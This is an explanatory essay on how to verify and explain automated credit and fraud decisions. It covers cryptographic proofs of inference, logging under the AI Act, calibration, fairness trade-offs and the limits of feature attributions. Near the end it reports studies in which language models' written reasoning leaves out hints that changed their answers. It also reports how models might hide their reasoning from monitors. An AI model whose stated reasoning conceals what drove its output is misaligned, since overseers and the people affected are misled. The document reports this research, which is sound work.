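Each system proves something narrower than "this model wrote this reply". By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. It does not check the random choices that language models usually make between likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. It handles randomness much as Kroll's lottery does, by taking the seed from a number that the user supplies. But each Sable proof leaks a little information, and after about 19,000 proofs an outsider could reconstruct the model's parameters, so Sable suits models whose parameters are already public.

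A more basic difficulty is that proof systems work with whole numbers, while companies normally run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds constantly and can give slightly different results on different machines. Unlike the loan formula, a neural network loses some precision when converted to whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version of one model gave a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. On a broad exam-style test, it answered 81.8% of questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the original.

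An operator can accept that loss and run the whole-number version for everyone. If it keeps running the original, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer, because the two versions disagree. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) considers this a more serious flaw than the cost and proposes proofs about the model companies actually run. The prover checks a random sample of the steps and allows for rounding errors.

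That solves one problem by relaxing the standard. At Song's default settings, a company could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, in every response and still pass. Such a check is a sensible way to catch a company that secretly uses a much cheaper model, since nearly all the steps would then be wrong. It would not help a refused applicant, whose complaint may concern a single altered number. The company can lower the threshold from a half to a tenth, but proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also relies on sampling and handles a model with 70 billion parameters, although most of its timings come from single runs.

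Most systems that score people for credit or benefits are far smaller than the models Sable handles. Even a lender's model with 500 variables would be tiny by comparison. The technique has been practical for such systems for some time, but nobody requires operators to use it. A commitment fixes only the finished model. Showing how a developer trained it takes a separate proof, which *zkLLMPoT* (2026) attempts for large language models.

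### Logs, re-runs and secure chips

Regulators have easier ways to check consistency, and the law currently relies on the simplest, which is logging. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that developers and operators can trace risks and monitor how the system works. Operators must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Like the other high-risk duties, the logging requirements apply to uses such as credit and hiring from December 2027.

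A log is the operator's own account, and Article 12 does not itself require anyone to make logs tamper-evident or show them to the people they concern. According to *noze's Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, logs are nevertheless the level of proof companies can offer auditors in practice today, and Amazon's Bedrock service does not log requests to AI models by default. A simple improvement would be for the operator to publish a cryptographic commitment to its log every day. The operator could still write a false entry, but could not alter it months later when someone complained.

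An auditor can also re-run decisions. With the lender's formula and records, a regulator could recompute ten thousand scores in seconds and compare them with the letters the lender sent. If the lender had published A in advance, the regulator would also know that the lender had not invented the formula afterwards. An overseer who is allowed to see everything therefore gets almost all the benefit of Kroll's method from a commitment and a re-run. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra work when the people who need convincing are not allowed to see the rule or the data, or do not trust the overseer. For example, a US government auditor is unlikely to reassure visa entrants who distrust the US government.

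Re-running a large model is harder. The auditor needs the same parameters, software versions and type of chip, and the number of requests the machine was processing at the time. Given all that, researchers have reproduced outputs exactly, including by imitating several generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Re-running is also expensive, so an auditor might check only a sample. If an operator broke its rule in 1% of 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If it broke the rule only once, to favour a manager's relative, the chance would be 3%.

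Secure hardware is another option. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they are running, and the operator cannot forge the signature. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but as Song points out, it requires trusting the manufacturer's keys and software. noze notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 chips guard against. This matters more here than in ordinary computer security, because the organisation under suspicion may own the building where the chips are.

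Researchers have also tried proofs with weaker mathematical guarantees. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few of them for checking. It depends on an assumption about how neural networks behave, which the researchers tested but which is not a cryptographic guarantee. The proofs also disclose some of the model's parameters.

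### Proving code correct

Kroll's proofs show that an operator ran a particular program. Formal verification addresses whether the program does what its designers intended. Engineers write down a property, such as "this program never reads memory it should not", which the Heartbleed flaw violated, and prove mathematically that it holds for every input the proof covers. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof can cover cases that nobody thought to try.

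The method used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues expected the work required to fall steeply over the coming decades. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would bring this about, since a model can write the proofs and its mistakes do no harm. A small, trusted checking program rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again.

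An engineer might prove, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But Kroll and colleagues warn that such a proof shows only that the program matches its specification, the properties its engineers wrote down. The specification may still be incomplete or unlawful.

Formal verification could close one gap in the table above. The lender could prove that its program calculates the published formula correctly, including for joint applications and missing entries, and then prove that it ran that program on every application. FlashProve's developers proved in the language Lean that its protocol is sound, but they only tested the programs that carry it out.

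A verified program will run a biased neural network as faithfully as an unbiased one, because the bias is in the learned parameters and not in the code that multiplies them. To prove that the model is fair, someone would have to define fairness as a property of the model itself, and people disagree about the definition. A lender could aim for equal approval rates for men and women, or for equal repayment rates among the men and women it approves. If the two groups' finances differ, a single formula may not be able to achieve both. Kroll and colleagues leave this contested choice to policymakers, and describe only how an operator could prove that it had followed the chosen definition.

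Even with an agreed definition of fairness, it would be hard to prove once and for all that a model meets it. Approval rates depend on who applies, whereas a program's ability to read the wrong part of memory doesn't depend on who uses it. The lender's formula could approve men and women at equal rates in a city where they have similar jobs and debts, and the same formula could approve them at unequal rates in the next city. The lender could prove that its model passed a fairness test on last year's applications, which is worth knowing, but as Amsterdam found, a model can still go wrong with new applicants.

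## The case for stating how sure a system is

Proof that a lender ran the same model on every application does not show how often the model is wrong. Confidence measures address that gap. New and Castro describe a bank that refers a payment to a human reviewer if its system is only 80% confident of fraud. The bank does not need to know why the system produced that figure, only whether the figure is reliable and what to do at each level of confidence.

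Reporting a system's confidence is useful even when the system is too opaque for anyone to explain, as with Deep Patient. The operator sets confidence thresholds that determine which cases the system settles alone and which go to people. A regulator can then compare the confidence figures with actual outcomes without examining the model's inner workings.

### What 80% means

New and Castro call such figures "confidence intervals", which obscures what the bank has to check. The 80% is the probability the system gives that a single payment is fraudulent, whereas a confidence interval is a range around an estimate, and its width depends on how much data went into the estimate. Suppose the bank looks back at 1,000 payments that scored 80% and finds that 800 were fraudulent. The 95% confidence interval for the fraud rate among such payments runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. With 100,000 payments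 and the same fraud rate, the interval would narrow to about 79.75% to 80.25%, but whether the next payment with that score is fraudulent would be just as uncertain.

The bank needs its scores to be calibrated, so that for every score p:

share of frauds among payments that score p = p

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of predictions. A single payment either is a fraud or isn't, so no single outcome can show that a score of 80% was wrong. An auditor has to group payments with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its fraud rate. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and fraud rate, weighted by group size. If half the payments have an average score of 10% and a fraud rate of 6%, and the other half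 have an average score of 80% and a fraud rate of 70%, the error is 7 percentage points.

To be useful, a score must distinguish between cases as well as be calibrated. If one payment in 100 is fraudulent, a system that gives every payment a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone find the fraud. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this ability to tell cases apart discrimination, in the statistical sense. Its standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent payment scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

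### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that wrongly blocking an honest payment costs 20 euros and missing a fraud costs 180. For a payment with a fraud probability of p, the expected costs are:

blocking: 20 × (1 − p)

allowing: 180 × p

Blocking is cheaper when 180p is greater than 20(1 − p), which works out as:

p > 20 / (20 + 180) = 10%

The bank should block even some payments that are probably honest, because a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Allowing New and Castro's payment would cost 144 euros on average, compared with 4 euros for blocking it.

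Human review is a third option. If a review costs 5 euros and always reaches the right answer, it is the cheapest choice for scores between about 3% and 75%. A payment that scores 80% is above that range, so the bank should block it without review. New and Castro's decision to send it to a person makes sense only if wrongly blocking a payment costs more than 25 euros.

That cost depends on whose losses the bank counts. Twenty euros might cover the bank's call to apologise, but a customer whose rent payment fails could lose much more. If a wrongly blocked payment costs 180 euros, the threshold for blocking without review rises from 10% to 50%. Fraud data can't settle which figure is right, because how to weigh the bank's money against the customer's trouble is a policy choice, and a regulator who checks only the scores will miss it.

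The calculation also fails if the scores are wrong. Suppose payments that score slightly above 10% are fraudulent only 4% of the time. Under the original costs, the bank would block them all, at an average cost of 19.20 euros each, to avoid an average loss of 7.20 euros.

To find such errors, an operator has to know the outcomes, which its own decisions can hide. The bank hears about a missed fraud when the customer complains, but it may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. The imaginary lender has a worse problem, because its 70% repayment figure for a score of 500 comes from loans made before it introduced the cut-off, and it has refused everyone with that score since. It could update the figure by approving a small random sample of applicants below 560 and accepting some losses.

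### Sets of answers instead of a single number

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. It guarantees that the set contains the true answer at a rate the operator chooses, even when the model's probabilities are poor.

Suppose the bank wants the set to omit the true answer at most 10% of the time. It takes 99 past payments whose true status it knows and which it did not use to train the system. For each one it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the system gave to the true answer. A fraud the system rated 85% likely to be fraud has an error score of 0.15, and one rated 20% likely has a score of 0.80. The bank sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cutoff, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90.

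For a new payment, the set includes every answer whose error score is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.70, a payment with an 80% fraud probability gets the set {fraud}, because "fraud" has an error score of 0.20 and "honest" has 0.80. A payment with a 60% fraud probability gets {fraud, honest}, and the bank can send the payment to a person.

The method works because, if the new payment comes from the same source as the other 99, its error score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cutoff, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will often return both answers and leave people to decide between them.

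The guarantee depends on new cases resembling old ones, but fraudsters change their methods once the bank learns to stop them. The rate can then fall below 90% without warning until the bank collects new cases.

The guarantee is also only an average over all payments. If 1% of payments are frauds, a system that always returned {honest} would be right 99% of the time and miss every fraud. The bank can fix this by calculating one cutoff from past frauds and another from past honest payments, but it cannot keep dividing payments into narrower groups until the guarantee holds for every possible kind. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk, Lei and Wasserman with showing that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data.

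The 90% doesn't apply to the payments that the bank settles automatically, either. Suppose that 50 of 100 payments get both answers and go to a person. Those 50 sets always contain the correct answer, so all ten errors could fall among the other 50, which would make 20% of the automatic decisions wrong. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for directly controlling the error rate among automatic decisions in workflows where one AI system writes answers and another scores them. Before deployment, experts check a selection of answers, and their verdicts determine the score an answer needs to be released without review. Simpler rules, which released answers after consistently high scores, either exceeded a 5% limit on errors or released answers for at most 1.3% of the tasks.

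### Right on average, wrong for one group

An average can also hide a fault that falls on particular people. Suppose 1,000 payments score 80%, and the bank's customers belong to two groups:

| Group | Payments that score 80% | Frauds | Actual fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| B | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The total is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would approve the system. But for group B, a score of 80% corresponds to a true probability of 60%. Suppose the bank has a person review payments scored up to 75% and blocks those scored higher. It would then block all of group B's payments scored 80%, even though a person should review them. Of the payments scored 80%, the bank wrongly blocks 40% of those from group B and 15% of those from group A.

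An auditor can find this fault by checking calibration in each group, provided the groups are large enough. Six frauds among ten payments would prove little, because a true rate of 80% would still produce six or fewer about one time in eight. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this year's amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases.

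### Calibration against equal error rates

Suppose the bank corrects its scores so that a score of 80% or 20% means the same for every customer. It scores 1,000 suspicious payments from younger customers and 1,000 from older ones, and blocks those that score 80%.

| | Younger customers | Older customers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that score 80% | 500 | 200 |
| Payments that score 20% | 500 | 800 |
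| Actual frauds | 500 | 320 |
| Honest payments that the bank blocks | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |
| Frauds that the bank misses | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, yet an honest younger customer is more than three times as likely to have a payment blocked. The cause is the difference in base rates, meaning that 50% of the younger group's payments are frauds and 32% of the older group's. The error rates are tied together by arithmetic:

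false alarm rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Precision is the share of blocked payments that are frauds, here 80% in both groups. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the system makes no false alarms or catches no frauds. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published a more general version of this result in 2016. They showed that, outside special cases such as perfect prediction, scores cannot be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups for honest members and for fraudulent members.

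The bank could bring the error rates closer together by using a different threshold for each group, but it would then treat two equally risky payments differently because of the customers' ages. A law that required both calibration and equal error rates would usually be impossible to obey, so legislators have to choose between them or say how much of each they will give up.

### Language models and their stated confidence

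A fraud detector is designed to produce a number, but a language model produces text, so its confidence can mean the probabilities it assigned to the words, a percentage it writes when asked, or the amount of hedging in its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by another, and that users see only the text. They found dozens of test results but no calibration figures in the developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also cite evidence that the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant makes calibration worse. Most tests reward guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

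Independent researchers have measured how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, which the developers left out. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depended on difficulty, as it does with people. Most models were underconfident on easy science questions. On the hardest version of a test that involved guessing someone's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34% confidence when the true probability was under 10%. Across the whole test, the five models that work through a problem before answering had almost no gap, while the six simpler chat models were 14 points too confident.

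*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 mostly newer models using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. These scores are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, because the two models in question tied to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The scores show more clearly that newer models are not always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, behind Google's previous generation.

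The largest gap between estimated and actual success appeared in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and then try them. Among the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. The design exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a list of the conjectures with the highest estimates will include many that the model overrated. The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures, since the model settled four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70.

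An operator with enough past results can use that kind of ordering by replacing each stated figure with the success rate that usually goes with it. Here "75% or higher" would become about 24%, although 17 cases are too few to rely on. Recalibration can correct the numbers, but it doesn't change their order, and when the order is mediocre, a threshold strict enough to screen out most errors also withholds many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71, within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that they found in published work on factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5%, an operator would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, the operator would have to withhold about 28%.

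### Whether people can settle the doubtful cases

Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if people do better on them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and over 420 online participants, on questions that ranged from long documents to spotting deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using confidence to route each question to whichever side was likely to do better raised that to 69.3%. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The questions the model was least sure about were also hard for people working without help, who got 28.4% right, compared with the model's 37.7%.

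Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had better results with fact-checking. They gave participants statements to judge true or false, along with GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each was true. People did better than the model when this probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The best policy was therefore to automate the confident cases and send the rest to people. It was right 74.9% of the time, 1.6 percentage points more than the model alone and 2.6 points more than people who saw every probability and made every decision themselves. But the participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, far fewer cases would go to people and the gain over full automation would be negligible.

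Both experiments used members of the public. A bank's fraud investigator can telephone the customer and get information the model does not have. Human review is most likely to be worthwhile when the reviewer can get such information, and least likely when the reviewer only rereads the file the model has already processed.

### How people respond to a confidence figure

Many operators keep a person in charge of every decision and show them the system's confidence. Participants in the fact-checking experiment gave too little weight to confident predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the model was certain were true than on those it was completely unsure about.

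People seem especially reluctant to follow a confident system when it makes an accusation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written statements were lies, with help from what they were told was an AI lie detector. People departed further from its verdicts when it was more confident, especially when it indicated a lie. The participants' involvement either made the results worse or made no difference. A fraud alert is also an accusation, so a bank's reviewers might approve the payments it most needs to stop. But the lie detector was fictitious and the participants had no training, and reviewers who see hundreds of alerts a week may become less reluctant to act on them.

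Practice helps when people find out quickly whether the system was right. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people saw an AI system's confidence and judged whether its answer was correct, with immediate feedback on each of 50 attempts. Those with an overconfident system improved from 55% correct to 87%, and those with an underconfident one from 62% to 88%. When high confidence meant that the system was probably wrong, 44% of people never properly adapted. The task was easy, however, since someone who used the confidence figures perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and will rarely learn anything about the applicants they refused.

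A system's stated confidence is also least informative when people need it most, which is when they disagree with the system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who teamed up with AI systems. The teams beat both the people and the systems playing alone, but when a player and a system disagreed, the system's stated confidence was little better than chance at showing whether it was right. Yet people tend to trust a system too much when it gives no confidence figure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people who read a language model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that their confidence in its answers was a worse guide to which answers were correct than the model's own confidence.

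### What Article 15 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions they give to operators. The AI Act does not require a confidence figure for each decision. From December 2027, Article 15 will cover the imaginary lender's system but probably not the bank's, because the credit scoring entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

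Declared accuracy describes a system's record over many cases, not its confidence in any one of them. Even if a developer truthfully declares that a credit model predicts repayment correctly 90% of the time, a loan officer won't know whether a particular applicant is an easy case or a toss-up. The 90% might also mean little, because a model that approves everyone achieves it if nine borrowers in ten repay. Article 15 leaves the choice of metric largely to developers and asks the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

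One paragraph of Article 15 is relevant to the lender's missing outcomes. If a system keeps learning after its release, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its future data. A model that learns only from the loans it approved has this risk, because its data never include evidence that a refusal was wrong. But the duty does not apply to a model that stays fixed, even if its figures are out of date.

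Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are each right 90% of the time, but only one assigns low confidence to its wrong answers. Their developers could make identical declarations under Article 15. An operator who wanted to send doubtful applications to a loan officer would also have to ask for calibration figures for each group, which Article 15 does not require the developer to have.

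## Whether explanations are true and useful

A loan applicant who is refused may have a legal right to reasons, however well calibrated the lender's scores are. That right protects the applicant only if the reasons accurately describe what drove the decision and the applicant can use them. Supporters of explanation duties mostly assume that lenders can meet both conditions. Critics doubt that lenders can do so when a model is too complex for a person to follow.

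The imaginary lender can explain its formula by writing it out. A lender with a neural network usually relies on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program produces after the model has given its output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each factor raised or lowered the result.

### Dividing up the missing points

An attribution always starts from a comparison, because an applicant's score can only be low relative to some other score. For a formula as simple as the lender's, each factor takes one line:

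points lost = points per unit × difference from the comparison applicant

Suppose the average applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.30, six years in the job and no missed payments, and so scores 600. The refused applicant scored 500. Debt accounts for 200 × 0.10 = 20 points of the 100-point gap, employment for 10 × 4 = 40 and the missed payment for the other 40. The lender could instead compare the refused applicant with someone it barely approved, who has a ratio of 0.20, four years in the job and one missed payment, and scores 560.

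| Factor | Points lost against the average applicant | Points lost against the barely approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 40 |
| Employment | 40 | 20 |
| Missed payment | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Debt is the smallest reason in one column and the largest in the other. The missed payment does not count as a reason in the second column because both applicants have one. As with the choice of averages under American credit rules, both columns are correct, and someone who knows the whole formula still cannot tell from it which column gives the main reason.

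SHAP, the best-known attribution method, extends the calculation to models in which factors interact. It starts from the comparison applicant, switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time and records how far each switch moves the score. Because that movement can depend on the order of the switches, SHAP averages it for each factor over all possible orders. The average is called the factor's Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

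Suppose the lender changed its rule to deduct 40 points for a missed payment only from people with less than three years in the job. The program starts from the average applicant. If it switches the missed payment first, the score does not change until it also switches employment, so it attributes all 40 points to employment. In the opposite order, it attributes them to the missed payment. Averaging the two orders attributes 20 points to each. But removing the missed payment would restore all 40 points, so an applicant who read "missed payment: −20" as a forecast would expect half the real gain.

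The program also needs a rule for what value a factor takes before it is switched on. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compare eight versions of Shapley values that use different rules. Some set the factor to zero or to the average, and others draw it from other people's files. An exact calculation would have to try every combination of factors, and 500 factors have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, so in practice the software estimates the Shapley values.

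### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a refused loan where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against.

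The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets, including the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders. The rankings generally differed more on the German loans, which had 20 factors to rank instead of seven. On photographs, however, SHAP and another method called LIME produced nearly the same rankings.

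Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of practitioners' responses (12 of 14) described either an arbitrary way of resolving disagreements between explanation methods, such as picking a favourite, or no way at all. Because the sample is so small, the interviews and tests are better evidence than this percentage.

Two explanations can disagree and both be right if they answer different questions, as the two columns in the loan table do. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on cases similar to the applicant's, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. An applicant can rarely tell which question a letter listing "main reasons" answers. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make letters more consistent, but methods that agree can still mislead an applicant about what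 to change.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Most refused applicants want to know what would happen if they changed something. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot in general be used to determine this.

Suppose a learned model gives 40 fewer points for two years in the job than for six. Measured against someone with six years, the attribution for employment is −40, however the model scores the years in between. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a third year would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

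The theorem covers any test that uses only an attribution to decide whether a change to a factor would affect the output. The test's sensitivity is the share of factors with an effect that it catches, and its specificity is the share without one that it clears. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no such test can guarantee better than:

sensitivity + specificity = 100%

Tossing a coin achieves the same, with 50% for each. This is a worst-case guarantee, so attributions could still work well on the models that companies build. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approvals. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the applicant sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

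The theorem does not apply to linear models such as the loan formula, where the weights can be calculated directly from the attributions. For complex models, a more direct test is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten factors, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, provided its output cannot change too steeply. Running a credit model that many times is easy, although the number of runs needed grows very quickly as more factors change together.

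Correlated factors cause a different problem. Income and the debt-to-income ratio contain much of the same information, so a model can rely on either, and chance in training may decide which. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of such factors can at once be faithful to the model, stay stable when the developer retrains it, and include every factor. They checked the proof in Lean. In their lending illustration, 20 retrainings of a model on the same data could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half.

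The distortion can be large. One common technique, gradient boosting, builds many small decision trees in sequence. In an idealised version with two equally informative factors, the one that the first tree happens to use gets more credit than its twin by a factor of:

1 / (1 − correlation²)

With a correlation of 0.8, that is about 2.8 times as much. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the attributions of 25 or more models makes the ranking steadier, but equally informative factors are then tied.

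This result matters more to a regulator who asks what drives approvals in general than to an applicant whom one particular model refused. A ranking can be true of that model even if a retrained model would have a different one. But when a lender's audit ranks income first and a proxy for race far below it, an equally accurate model might have reversed them, so a regulator should not accept a single ranking as proof that a lender does not discriminate.

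### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations can work when developers are debugging their own model and want the explanation to be right. They argue that these explanations don't work when a lender is writing to someone who may sue, because the lender, which wants an explanation that is hard to challenge, makes all the choices that shape it: the method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself.

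In a small artificial example, switching the reference group from people in the applicant's own group to the whole population moved almost all the credit for the decision from one factor to another. Counterfactual explanations leave just as much room for choice. For a typical complex model trained on the German loan data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of those that held for one model also held for a second model that had made the same decision.

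A lender can exploit this without writing anything untrue. If it expected an age discrimination complaint, it could compare the refused applicant with the barely approved one. Debt would then rank first, and the points attributed to employment, which counts against young people, would fall from 40 to 20. Companies can also manipulate the post-hoc explanations themselves.

Bordt and colleagues add that regulators gain little from checking such explanations. To check them, a regulator must be able to run the model on inputs of its choice, and with that access it could test for discrimination directly. This argument is persuasive for regulators but less so for applicants, who have no such access and need to know how to respond to a particular refusal. A regulator could also limit the lender's discretion by prescribing the explanation method and the reference group, but the lender could still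 choose among equally accurate models with different explanations.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the reader. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some could see the model's formula.

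People who saw a model's two-factor formula were the best at guessing what apartment prices it would predict. For ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, although most would have done better if they had. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

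The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment in front of them. In the experiment without the effect, participants had written down their own estimates before they saw the model. In another, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the effect. These simple fixes suggest that the problem lies partly in how people encounter a formula. The researchers had designed the test by reading the formula and noticing the weight on bathrooms, so a clear model did help people find its faults when they had the time and a reason to look.

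Post-hoc explanations have not clearly helped professionals make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Reviewers saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate, though the margins of error were too wide to rule out a modest gain or loss. With three of the versions, the odds that a reviewer reported greater confidence rose by 50 to 60%.

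Explanations in ordinary language may have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), these explanations raised people's acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall results improved because they trusted the system more and it was often right, so the improvement is not evidence that they got better at telling good advice from bad.

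Some explanation designs have worked better. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites another in which explanations of causes helped people notice when an AI system was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the benefit of AI support in general depends on the task, and the same is probably true of explanations.

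All these experiments tested people making decisions, whereas a right to an explanation mainly serves people subject to them. If an explanation cites "one missed payment", the loan officer has no reason to doubt it, but the applicant knows whether the payment was theirs. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against relying on explanations to make human reviewers vigilant, but much weaker evidence against giving explanations to applicants.

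### Reasoning that language models write down

A lender that used a language model to assess applications could ask it for reasons, and the reply would be fluent and clear. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether such reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

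Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The method is still useful because it detects omissions that a reader could not find from the reasoning alone. For example, a model could mark down applicants from one postcode but produce a plausible explanation that mentions only their debt.

Written reasoning is more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested models on tasks that required working through intermediate steps and found that they had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read those steps. Credit decisions may lack this protection, since a model could well assess an application without writing anything down.

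### Models that are their own explanation

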